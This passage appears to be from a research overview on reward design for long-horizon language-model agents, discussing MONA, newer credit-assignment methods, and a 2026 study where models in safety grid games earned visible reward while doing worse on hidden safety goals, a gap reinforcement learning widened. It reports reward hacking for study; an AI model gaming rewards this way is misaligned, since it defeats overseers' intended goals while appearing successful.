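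Most recent methods for training long-running agents use more information about outcomes to set each step's reward. *TRACE* (2026) credits each turn with the progress made over the next few turns and with the final result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates each step's credit from information available only after the episode ends. Both aim to help agents learn faster from rare rewards. The reasoning behind MONA implies that they would also credit a step that helped set up a successful reward hack.

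Better credit assignment doesn't fix a flawed reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of classic safety grid games. Before any training, the models scored well on the visible reward and worse on hidden safety goals. Reinforcement learning widened the gap because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they found safer ones. Standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment did not solve the problem.

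For future work, Lindner most wanted a realistic demonstration. He suggested starting from a task for which people want the best possible agent, then working out how to provide approval for it. When the project began, language-model agents were too weak for reinforcement learning over many steps to work well, but he expected this to be much easier by 2025.
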